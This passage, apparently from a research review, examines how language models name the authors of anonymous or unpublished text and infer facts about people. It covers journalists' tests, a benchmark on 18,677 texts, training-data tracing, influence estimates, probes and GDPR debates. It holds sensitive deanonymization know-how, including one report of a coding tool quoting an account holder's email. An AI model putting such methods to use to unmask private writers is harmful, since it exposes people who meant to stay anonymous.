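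In Wen and Li's tests, raising GPT-5.6 Terra's reasoning effort from none to the maximum increased its accuracy from 38.9% to 48.1%. It also increased the share of interviews in which the model searched for the right person by name, from 6.0% to 33.9%. At maximum effort, the model had usually found the name in earlier search results rather than recalled it. Extra reasoning can therefore improve retrieval as well as inference and recall.

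Lermen and colleagues' conclusion that memorization alone can't explain their results is still probably right, but Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for it in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They gave models the film ratings of 1,000 anonymous Netflix users and a few ratings from one of them, with the scores and dates slightly altered. The models had to find the matching record without web access. From just two ratings, GPT-5 found it 79.2% of the time. An older matching algorithm, which has no training data to recall, found it 56% to 60% of the time from two ratings and over 98% of the time from eight. The supplied records clearly contained enough information to make most of the matches.

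A more direct test of the argument would compare how much reasoning helps with real and invented people. Researchers could write equally detailed profiles of both, supply the same kind of candidate list and run each model at low and high reasoning effort. If high effort helped equally with both groups, recall would not be needed to explain the gain. If it helped more with the real people, recall would be a likely reason, although the researchers would first have to check that the real profiles didn't contain more familiar names.

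## Naming the author of unpublished writing

Some models can name the author of a passage without web search or a list of candidates, even if the passage has never been online. The model has to infer who fits the text and recall that person's name from training data, as in Wen and Li's tests on new interviews without search. Here, though, the text is the person's own writing, so its style may be a clue as well as its content.

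The journalist Kelsey Piper reported the best-known case in April 2026 in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument. She gave 125 words of an unpublished column about a Ukrainian television comedy to Claude Opus 4.7, which named her as the most likely author. She also tried other drafts and other chatbots.

| Unpublished text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
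| Political column, 125 words | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K.J. Parker | not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | not reported |

A week earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had attributed the film review to Elizabeth Sandifer.

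### Ruling out the account and the passage

Several controls suggest that Claude did not get Piper's name from her account. She used incognito mode, had memory switched off and kept no information about herself in the account. A friend got the same result on his own computer, and so did Piper when she used the API, the interface for programmers. The API test is the strongest control because the model normally receives only the text that the caller sends.

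Incognito mode alone would not have kept information about the user out of the chat. A commenter on the LessWrong post *claude knows who you are* reported that an incognito chat's context still included the user's approximate location. Custom instructions carry over too. One of Piper's readers first got other names for Piper's text, most of them on a list of favourite writers in the reader's saved preferences. After deleting the list, the reader repeatedly got Piper's name.

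Unpublished writing can also end up in the training data. Piper tests each new model on her drafts, and companies can train on chats if the user's settings allow it. Patrick Stevens, in *Claude knows who you are*, avoided this problem by using a passage he wrote on April 17, the day after Anthropic released Opus 4.7. It describes a move in Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a sport he had hardly ever mentioned online. He cleared his custom instructions, changed his account name to "Unknown Visitor" and told Claude not to search.

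Claude named Patrick Stevens from the passage, but in a separate chat it replied that it knew nothing about him. The two answers are consistent because the question in that chat was about an anonymous user. The denial suggests that his details were missing from the context, though only as far as we can trust a model's account of itself. It doesn't show that Claude had learned nothing in training about a writer called Patrick Stevens.

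He also told Claude in the prompt that it had identified him before from his published writing, which hints at the kind of person to look for. Without the passage, the prompt never produced his name. However, his success rate fell from about 90% one day to about 15% the next, and he couldn't explain why.

### Style, topic and biographical clues

A passage can point to its author through its style, its topic or details of the author's life. Suppose Halina, the dental nurse, writes an unsigned email that mentions interpreting for Polish patients in Leeds on Tuesdays. A model trained on the clinic's newsletter could connect those details to her name, but it could not recognize her style because somebody else wrote the newsletter.

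The trials rarely separate these clues. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who gave Opus 4.7 shorter and shorter passages of her unpublished writing. The model needed 1,441 words to identify her from a romance novel she had started almost 20 years earlier and 1,132 words from a more recent science fiction novel, but as few as 124 words from the eulogy for her mother. She had removed some of the most specific biographical details from the eulogy, but others may have remained. Each figure is the shortest success among several attempts, so other passages of the same length may well have failed.

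In *Automated Deanonymization is Here*, the blogger jefftk (2026) gave three unpublished paragraphs to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and each model named the right author every time. One paragraph was an email to the board of a dance organization about which way to run the fans, a topic few other writers would share. None of the models identified the author from any of four college essays from 2003, so a change of style or subject may have been enough to hide the author.

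Stevens's jiu-jitsu passage is better evidence that Claude recognized style, because the topic should have made him a less likely guess. But commenters noticed British phrasing in it, and one of them got Claude to name Stevens only after telling it that the text was British. If Claude had already guessed that the writer was one of the bloggers around LessWrong, his nationality would have left far fewer candidates. Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer from the same community, reported that Opus 4.7 had named him when he asked only about the writer's native language. But another Finn in that community had told Sotala that Claude kept attributing his own writing to Sotala.

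The models' explanations don't establish which clue they used. Claude justified naming Piper as the film review's author by saying that the film is famously loved by effective altruists, whose movement she is associated with. Piper doubts this is true and suspects that the models invent such reasons after choosing a name.

### A test on 18,677 texts

The most systematic evidence comes from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which also tested whether models could detect AI writing and name the company behind it. In the tests on human authors, the researchers gave each model one text and asked for the author's name, or a username for Reddit, with reasons and a confidence level. The models had no web access, candidate list or other writing samples. The researchers ran nearly all of these tests through an API, because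 in an early run the coding tool Claude Code had quoted the account holder's email address when attributing that person's own text.

The researchers used two kinds of text to rule out memorization. The first was peer reviews whose authors had never been publicly identified. These included 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, and 398 reviews that six researchers contributed from their own files. The second was text that appeared online after September 22, 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Before testing, the researchers removed names, author biographies and similar direct identifiers, but left citations of the author's own work.

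| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.4% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Contributed reviews | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Published journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| Language-technology papers | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
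| Stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

Naming any co-author of a paper counted as correct. About half of the published journal reviews were probably AI-written, according to detection software. Excluding those reviews raised Fable 5.2's accuracy on journal reviews to 39.3%.

Opus 5.5 gives the clearest evidence of inference on the recent texts, because it was already public when they appeared. Fable 5.2 came out after the researchers had collected those texts. Its reported knowledge cutoff is June 2026, but later stages of its training may have used newer data. Still, memorization of the recent texts probably doesn't explain Fable 5.2's overall lead, because it was also highly accurate on the private reviews.

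### Writers the models know and writers they don't

If naming an author requires recall, models should fail on people with little public writing. Piper found that they did when she tested passages by friends who publish almost nothing under their own names. Desai and colleagues found the same pattern on a much larger scale. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over a year, but only 2% of those by users with none. It also correctly attributed all 34 stories by writers with at least 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of stories by writers with no profile there.

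The researchers also gave the models only a name or username and asked them to rate its familiarity from 0 to 3. Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 40 of the 71 stories by people with an average rating of at least 1.5, but of only one of the 135 stories by the rest. Such self-reports are often unreliable, but these predicted a result that the researchers could check. Opus 5.5's ratings also predicted the results for Argon, which identified the writer of 53% of the stories by people Opus 5.5 had rated as familiar and of under 1% of the others.

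More reasoning helped mainly with writers who were slightly familiar to a model. For Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, accuracy rose from about 8% at low effort to around 40% at maximum effort. For very familiar accounts, it stayed close to 90%. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning helps models recall rare facts more than popular ones.

The link between familiarity and accuracy is strong evidence that recall is necessary, but well-known writers may also have more distinctive styles. To separate the two explanations, researchers could invent many bloggers, write posts for each, include posts by a random half of the bloggers in the training data, and test the model on new posts by all of them.

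A model can't name an author if the possible answers have no link to its training data. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) tested whether open models could choose among anonymous author labels without samples of the authors' writing. The best model, Gemma, was right 43.3% of the time with three labels (33.3% by chance) and 8.0% with 15 (6.7% by chance).

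### Separating style from content

To test how well a model could identify authors from topic alone, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords from each of 34 recent papers and asked for two researchers who worked on that problem. At least one was an author in 12% of cases. The figure rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% when the model received the full text and had to name the authors. For published reviews, the model identified the right reviewer in 2.0% of cases from the reviewed paper's title and abstract, and in 28.4% from the review itself.

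The broad topic doesn't explain most of the successes on reviews, but style isn't the only other explanation, because a full review also contains the reviewer's opinions, technical interests and preferred references. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 80% of the journal reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the others.

To test the role of style more directly, the researchers had Argon disguise each author's style while keeping the content, then asked Opus 5.5 and Argon to name the author again. On the contributed reviews, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%. On papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%. Wording seems to matter much more for the reviews than for the papers, although the rewriting may also have removed some identifying details.

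The researchers did not run these additional tests on the ICML reviews because their ethics approval didn't cover them, so we can't tell how much of the headline 55% is due to style, topic or biographical clues.

### Memorized novels and learned styles

Published text makes it harder to tell recall from inference, because a model may have memorized the passage along with its author's name. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the writer Tom Chivers replicated Piper's result with part of his 2019 book. Because that text was already published, his result is weaker evidence of inference than Piper's.

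Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, found that models differ in how far they rely on such memorization. They used sentences of 20 to 50 words from 81 novels by 27 authors, written between 1839 and 1937. Without fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B named the right author for 33% of the sentences, and Flan-T5 XL for only one. Llama did better on authors with longer Wikipedia pages. After fine-tuning on labelled sentences, both models were right more than half the time.

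Flan-T5 had shown almost no memorization, so it had probably learned the authors' styles during fine-tuning. It did much better than chance on a novel by each author that the researchers had left out of the fine-tuning data. Shuffling the words within each sentence sharply reduced its accuracy, even though this preserved the vocabulary and therefore much of the evidence about topic.

Llama's results were more mixed. Before fine-tuning, it recognized 88% of the Dickens sentences but only 1.3% of those by Marie Corelli. After fine-tuning, it recognized 44% of the Dickens sentences and 62% of the Corelli ones. Hicke and Mimno suggest that what the model learned about lesser-known authors replaced some of what it had memorized about popular ones.

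They took a correct answer before fine-tuning as a sign of memorized text, because they thought a base model was unlikely to already have a profile of each author's style. That may be reasonable for a model with 8 billion parameters, but the results on private reviews show that it does not hold for the strongest models. For those, only tests on new text can distinguish knowledge of a passage from knowledge of how its author writes.

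### Failures, wrong names and imitations

People who get a striking result are more likely to post about it. One LessWrong commenter imagined a thousand people trying the test and only the ten who succeeded reporting their results. The published cases would look the same whether the success rate was 1% or 90%, so they can show that a model sometimes names an author, but not how often.

A failure to name the author is also hard to interpret, because the model may have refused to answer. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 a short question about each of 500 Reddit comments, in a sample that included extra comments by familiar users. It gave the right username for 157 comments through the API but only 22 through Claude Code, where it usually declined to answer.

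Even a correct name is weak evidence if the model also gives that name for many other people's writing. When Piper tested a friend's Discord messages, Claude wrongly guessed Piper herself and another mutual friend. Mills argues in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that models attribute writing in a niche to its best-known writer. He had blogged for ten years but wasn't identified even from a published post that accidentally included his blog's title.

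Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. For two possible authors, A and B,

odds of A over B after reading = odds before reading × P(text | A) / P(text | B)

Suppose a passage fits a little-known blogger four times as well as it fits Piper, but the model starts with odds of 50 to 1 in favour of Piper because she is far more prominent. After the model reads the passage, the odds are still 50 × 1/4 = 12.5 to 1 in favour of Piper. Models may not calculate anything like this, but a strong preference for famous names would have the same effect. One of Piper's readers suggested that a model might also favour her because its training data associates her with asking chatbots to guess authors.

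Researchers could test this by counting how often a model wrongly names Piper. They could give it ten of her drafts and 200 texts by other writers on the same subjects, with the same prompt and similar lengths. If it answered "Piper" for nine of her drafts and 36 of the other texts, it would have identified 90% of her work, but only 9 of its 45 "Piper" answers, or 20%, would be right.

Across the recent public texts, 73% of Fable 5.2's answers were wrong, partly because the prompt asked for a best guess even when the model was unsure. But when it reported at least 25% confidence, which it did for a quarter of the texts, it was right 87% of the time. DeepSeek reported that much confidence for 72% of the texts and was right only 7% of the time. How strongly a confident answer supports an attribution therefore depends on which model gave it.

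Imitations are a harder test because they can share an author's style and favourite topics. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two Reddit comments in the style of each of 565 users, giving it only the username and the forum. They then asked the same model who had written them. It attributed at least one imitation to the imitated user for 74 (45%) of the 166 users whom it both rated as familiar and had identified from real comments, and for none of the 149 users who met neither condition.

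Opus 5.5 had no examples of the users' writing in its context, so it must have recalled something about how they write or what they write about. But Opus 5.5 was both the imitator and the judge, so it may have recognized its own idea of a user rather than an accurate imitation. The wrong attributions also show that recall can produce a wrong name, because the model matches a text to what it has learned about a person and has no record of who typed it.

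## Tracing an answer through the training data and inside the model

Researchers can investigate a single answer, such as a chatbot's statement that Halina interprets on Tuesdays, by searching the training data for its wording, estimating which documents affected it most, or measuring the model's internal activity as it produces the answer. Unlike a success rate over thousands of texts, these methods can help explain why the model gave that answer, but they require the training data, the weights or both, which the public rarely has.

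### Searching the training data

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that compares an OLMo model's answer with all of its published training data. For one model, that data is 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents.

The software first finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, leaving out any that lie inside a longer match or cross a sentence boundary. This takes seconds because the index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so in principle about 42 comparisons can locate a phrase among 4.6 trillion tokens.

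Next, the software multiplies together the training-data frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which are the least likely to match by accident. Five tokens that each make up 1% of the data have a product of 10⁻¹⁰, while two tokens that each occur once in a million have a product of 10⁻¹², so the shorter phrase ranks higher. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the researchers' speed test, the software keeps 23 stretches. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, merges overlaps, and ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and answer together.

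If the search finds the clinic's newsletter, that proves the newsletter was in the training data, whereas a membership test can only estimate whether it was. It doesn't prove that the newsletter caused the answer, because the day could have come from another page or a saved note. Ai2's Hanna Hajishirzi said in GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense." A match may also be a stock phrase. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates the method with a biography of Celine Dion, and one match is "performing at a young age and gained", which would fit almost any singer.

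Searching for exact wording also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports tests on computer code with renamed variables and other identifiers. Each new name split a long match into short ones that many programs share, so the true source no longer ranked first. For snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's ranking score was 30 to 45 percentage points below another method's. For a question about Halina, it is better to search for her name and read the pages that mention her. If her name never appears, recall is unlikely, unless a page misspelled it or described her without naming her.

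Anyone can use Ai2's tool, but only with OLMo models. Nobody seems to have measured how often it finds the real source of a fact about a private person. The blogger Simon Willison tried it on a conference biography of himself that an OLMo model had generated, but he is a public figure. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that the tool could make personal information in the training data easier to find.

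### Estimating a document's influence

Influence estimates approximate what removing a document and retraining would do to an answer, so they can rank documents whatever their wording.

Imagine a model with a single weight, which training has set to the value that gives the lowest average loss over n documents. Let g_doc be the slope of one document's loss at that value, meaning how fast its loss rises as the weight increases, and let g_ans be the same slope for the answer. H is the curvature of the average loss, or how sharply it rises on either side of its lowest point. Removing the document shifts the best weight by about g_doc / (nH), so

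change in the answer's loss ≈ (g_ans × g_doc) / (n × H)

With n = 1,000, g_doc = 3, g_ans = 2 and H = 0.5, removing the document raises the answer's loss by 6/500 = 0.012. The answer's probability therefore falls by about 1.2%, for example from 0.500 to 0.494. If g_doc and g_ans had opposite signs, removing the document would make the answer more likely.

H has a row and a column for every weight, and a real model has billions of weights. Nobody can compute a table that large, so each method approximates it differently. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest point, which it rarely does.

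Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence estimates to compare factual questions with reasoning questions. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as when the Beinecke Library opened, and 40 simple maths questions. Ranking all the training data for one question would have required about as much computation as pretraining, so they ranked a sample of 5 million documents.

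| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | Maths questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The researchers attribute the larger model's lower factual figure to more obscure questions. For maths, the same documents tended to influence answers to many questions of the same type, and these documents often explained the method. The documents that influenced answers to factual questions mostly didn't overlap in this way.

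This suggests a way to separate recall from inference about a person. If a model recalls that Halina interprets on Tuesdays, a few pages about her should strongly influence that answer and have little effect on answers about other nurses. If it infers from her email that she speaks Polish, general pages about Poland should influence similar answers about many people. However, a guess based on what is typical of people with her surname would probably produce the same pattern as inference. The study tested arithmetic rather than inferences about people, and a sample of the training data could easily miss the only page about someone.

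*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) raises doubts about the rankings for facts. The researchers trained small models with and without the sentences that supported certain facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They then tested the estimates on facts that only the model with those sentences had learned, 261 from Wikipedia and 52 from a collection of openly licensed text. Even with the best method, only 26% of the Wikipedia sentences ranked in the top ten, and 35% of those from the other collection, named both parts of the fact. With another method, 66% of the top Wikipedia sentences named only one part, such as Paris but not France.

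Not all of those sentences are errors, because a model can learn from them too. Sindlinger and colleagues had also removed sentences that named only one part if that name was uncommon in the data. *Rewriting History* (2025) likewise found signs that documents can help a model learn a fact without mentioning both parts. But some high rankings were probably artefacts. Short lines such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." scored highly, apparently because the method adjusts for the size of each sentence's gradient (its list of slopes), which gives a single name more weight in a short line.

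*LoRIF* (2026) reports a direct test of how well one method estimates the effect of a single training example. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained a small model once on all the data and 50 more times with one example left out, for a total of 2,550 runs. The method's estimates had a correlation of 0.36 with the real effects. The researchers had picked the examples at random, so most of them probably had small effects that were hard to rank. Estimates for the most influential examples might be more accurate, but 0.36 is too low to support a claim that one page caused one answer.

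*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that redundant copies and distracting documents lowered performance on data attribution. This is a serious problem for questions about people, since models are most likely to recall facts that appear on many pages.

Estimates may be more useful for groups of documents. *DATE-LM* (2025) trained a model on false facts, such as ones with "Canada" in place of "Italy", then removed the ten top-ranked examples for each person, place or thing and retrained. The new model repeated the false facts less often than models retrained after simpler methods chose which examples to remove. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that added up estimates across documents to find which kinds of text shaped a model's social reasoning.

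Even an accurate influence estimate may not identify a page that states the fact. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that further training on documents that stated a fact changed the model's probability for that fact much less than further training on the documents ranked highest by the paper's method. The two groups of documents overlapped more as models improved, but a gap remained for the largest model. None of these studies focused on private individuals.

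### Features that mark a name as known or unknown

When a model processes a name, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can break these down into features, which are patterns that tend to become active for one kind of content. Doing this requires access to the model's weights but not its training data.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features in Google's Gemma 2 models that were active almost only for names the models could answer questions about, and others that were active almost only for names they couldn't. One "unknown" feature was active for the made-up player Wilson Brown and for "Michael Joordan", a misspelling. The same features separated known from unknown names for basketball players, films, cities and songs. The researchers counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, so lucky guesses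 may have put some names in the wrong group.

They then changed the features while the model was answering. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names and, in one example, a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

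Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its "can't answer" features appear to be active by default in chats, and features for familiar names suppress them. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no record of him. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features, it named a seemingly random sport.

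A familiar name doesn't guarantee that the model can recall the fact in question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several "known" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. So these features affect whether a model attempts an answer but don't show whether it has learned the fact.

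The mechanism is also only partly understood. Activating Claude's "unknown name" features did not make it decline to answer the question about Michael Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The effect on refusals is clearer in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, changed the model's activations along a single direction linked to familiarity, which could raise its refusal rate for well-known names from 24% to 100% or lower the rate for unknown names from 73% to zero. Familiarity scores separated real names from invented ones in every model family tested. The scores also rose with a name's popularity in models adapted to Polish (correlations of 0.28 to 0.57),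 but the correlation was at most 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3.

Most of these experiments compare famous names with obscure or invented ones and provide little evidence about people who appear on just a few web pages. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) comes closer by including lower-league athletes and minor authors. It also reports that the number of tokens in a name alone separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.68. Researchers need to control for this cue, since a detector might treat a long name like Brzostek-Lowe as unfamiliar partly because of its length.

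### Predicting whether an answer came from the weights or the context

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Brink and colleagues trained probes on their Wikipedia passages, in which a missing name could come either only from the model's weights or only from the passage. On new passages, the best probes had F1 scores of about 0.95 to 0.96, far above those of the classifiers that read only the text.

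The probes did worse when the passage contained the right answer in an unrelated context. A simple probe scored 0.72 and a more complex one 0.54, close to chance. When both the weights and the passage could supply the answer, the simple probe labelled 87% of answers as coming from the passage. Brink and colleagues interpret this as the model tending to use the passage over its weights. But they couldn't independently check which source the model had used, so a biased probe could have given the same result.

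Researchers can get clearer labels by using prompts that contradict what the model learned in training. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) used false statements such as "Paris is the capital of Italy", so the answer showed whether the model had relied on the prompt or on its training. However, a probe trained on such conflicts may learn how the model resolves contradictions. Brink and colleagues' probe was trained without contradictions, yet it scored 0.77 to 0.81 on prompts of this kind, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for the earlier probe.

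Yu and colleagues measured how much a model's activations changed when they added a document to the prompt. These changes distinguished documents in the training data from others with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models. But the training documents were Wikipedia passages from before March 2017 and the others were from after January 2018, a gap like the one that skewed earlier membership tests. Matching the two groups by topic barely changed the results, but it didn't remove the gap in dates. The signal also collapsed on a different set of Wikipedia passages, which the researchers blame on flaws in that set.

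Adding noise to selected layers of the models reduced the detector's accuracy by 0.41 in one case and 0.02 in another. This is evidence that those layers carry information about membership, but the experiment did not test whether the noise changed the source of an answer. Yu and colleagues say that their method can't certify the source of an individual answer.

Another option is to train the model to report its sources accurately. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) measured whether user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool results or another AI's answers had influenced a response, then fine-tuned the model on corrected reports, such as a statement that it would not have given the answer without a particular search result. These reports have a better basis than explanations from a model without this training. But a report of "none", like the "knowledge" label in Afendulev and colleagues' tests,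 doesn't show whether the model recalled a fact about the person or guessed it from what is common in the population.

Brink and colleagues' labels have the same limitation, and their study used no personal data. The invented biographies from the Hubble experiments would allow a direct test. Researchers could ask a model about people whose biographies appeared 0 or 64 times in its training data, with and without the biography in the prompt, and check whether a probe distinguishes a nationality the model recalled from one it guessed from the name. This would require a separate label for population guesses, which existing probes don't have.

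## Consent, data rights and liability

Halina, the dental nurse, may never have used a chatbot, but other people can decide what happens to her data. A developer may have collected the clinic newsletter that lists her as interpreting on Tuesdays for training, and a colleague may have pasted one of her emails into a chat and asked what she is like. Recall depends on the developer's actions and contextual inference on the colleague's, so consent would have to cover what different people do, perhaps years apart.

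### Consent to training and consent to inference

Developers rarely ask the people named on web pages for permission to train on those pages. Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Developers often rely on "legitimate interest" instead, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), although its use for training is legally contested. This ground lets a company use personal data if it has a legitimate reason and the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh that reason.

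With contextual inference, whoever writes the prompt decides what information about a person to give the model. Halina might paste in her own email to check its grammar, without meaning to invite conclusions about her family. If a colleague pastes it, she has no say. The GDPR doesn't cover individuals acting for purely personal reasons, so a curious friend would have no duties under it, although the company running the chatbot still could. An employer who ran the same prompt on job applications would need its own legal basis.

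People also find it hard to consent to inferences about themselves because they don't anticipate them. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 people in the United States short comments from SynthPAI, a set of invented commenters. Each comment gave away one of eight attributes, such as age or location. Participants did only slightly better than chance at estimating which attributes a model could infer. After learning the answer, nearly half were concerned about including such a text in a chat.

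The participants then tried to rewrite the comments to block the inference, and succeeded in 28% of cases. They did better than Rescriber, a tool for removing personal details, but worse than ChatGPT. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective, which makes sense because "I rang my gran in Łódź" reveals as much as "I phoned my grandmother in Łódź". Replacing details with something vaguer, such as "I rang a relative", worked better. The participants were editing comments by invented people and might have been more careful with their own secrets, but even a careful user can't give informed consent to an inference they don't expect.

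### How users judge inferences about themselves

Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their chats. Their software extracted facts from each person's exported history, drew inferences from those facts and linked each inference to the messages behind it. Each participant chose six inferences to rate, and the software added six that it had classified as especially sensitive. One participant had only 11 inferences to rate, so there were 215 ratings.

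Participants gave the inferences an average comfort rating of 4.0 out of 5 and rated 77% of them as accurate, but 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort was much lower when an inference that felt intrusive was also surprising, averaging 1.74 compared with 3.17 when it was expected.

People were uncomfortable with 15 accurate inferences and 22 inaccurate ones. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the software mistook a detail in it for a fact about the participant. People wanted to correct or withdraw false inferences, but they often wanted to limit who could use accurate ones, so a single "delete my data" button would not meet both needs.

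Participants were fairly comfortable with the chatbot company using the inferences to improve later conversations (3.75). They were much less comfortable with advertisers using them to target ads (2.58) or outside tools using them to take actions (2.34). The study can't separate the effect of the recipient from that of the purpose, because it always paired each recipient with the same use. A 2025 survey of 300 ChatGPT users by Tran and colleagues, which Staufer and Morehouse describe, found that the recipient hardly mattered. Those users' judgments depended mainly on whether people had consented to the transfer and whether the data was anonymous.

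These results may not conflict. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study said they had chosen to deal with the chatbot company, so their preference for it may partly reflect consent. The study is therefore a limited guide to Halina's case, because its participants wrote the messages themselves and got a useful service in return, whereas she gets nothing when a colleague pastes in her email. In Staufer and Morehouse's audit, people saw what a model produced from their name alone, and 72% wanted to erase or correct such data.

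### Whether a model contains personal data

Someone who wants a fact removed from a model's weights first has to show that the weights contain personal data, which the GDPR defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. European regulators disagree about whether model weights contain such data.

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, accepts that a model usually holds no separate records about people but says that personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights. It therefore asks regulators to judge each model individually. They should treat a model as anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data: that somebody extracts that person's data directly from the model, and that somebody obtains it through queries, even by accident.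 Regulators should consider every method anyone is reasonably likely to use, along with its cost and the time it takes. They may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use.

The test covers every person, so a low average is not enough to pass it. Luo and colleagues' largest model completed few email addresses, but if it truly recalled even one, it might fail for that person. The EDPB also warns that a model's resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks.

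The opinion distinguishes recall from inference more clearly in its main text than in its references. Its test concerns people whose data the developer used in training, so a model that inferred something about a stranger from an email could still be anonymous. Yet a footnote on inferring information from models cites Staab and colleagues' study of Reddit comments. A regulator who used that study's results to argue that the weights contain personal data would be treating inference as recall.

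Five months earlier, the data protection authority of the German city-state of Hamburg had reached the opposite conclusion. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that models store no personal data. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which describes anyone. Its weights capture how such fragments tend to combine, which the authority considers a pattern in language, not information about a person. Earlier rulings by the EU's Court of Justice dealt with IP addresses and vehicle numbers, which the authority distinguishes from these fragments because they serve to identify a particular device or car. The authority adds that output can match training data by coincidence, and that proving otherwise takes expertise, money and access to the training data.

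The point about coincidence is sound, and the email experiments support it. The argument about fragments is weaker. The models in the Hubble experiments also split the names of invented people into tokens, but could still link those people to randomly generated email addresses. Getting such facts out doesn't always take a sophisticated attack, either. Wen and Li's models identified some people from anonymous interviews without any web search. The effort that the Hamburg DPA describes is largely that of proving where an answer came from, which someone who is merely curious about a person doesn't need to do.

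Experiments can't settle whether a recoverable fact legally counts as stored personal data, and there are intermediate positions. The law firm VISCHER (2024) argues that the prompt is the means of identifying someone, so the answer depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt in a given application. On this view, the same weights might contain personal data in a public chatbot but not in a tool that only sorts invoices. The data protection authority in Baden-Württemberg, another German state, also departs from Hamburg's view. It considers that a person may be identifiable from the numbers a system uses to represent data, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

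California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, states that personal information can exist in AI systems that are capable of outputting it. The state's privacy act already covered inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone, so it now explicitly covers both those inferences and personal information in AI systems. But the act excludes much publicly available information, and its right to deletion covers only what a business collected from the person. A Californian nurse might therefore be unable to make a developer delete a fact that it took from her clinic's public newsletter.

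### Which right fits which source

The GDPR gives people rights to see their data, correct it, have it erased and object to its use. Halina lives in Leeds, where the UK's version of the GDPR provides similar rights, though UK regulators don't have to follow the EDPB. Which of these rights would help her depends on where the chatbot's statement came from.

| Source | Where the data is | Right that fits best | Main difficulty |
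|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data recall | The developer's weights and training data | Access, correction or erasure | Finding and removing what the model has learned about the person |
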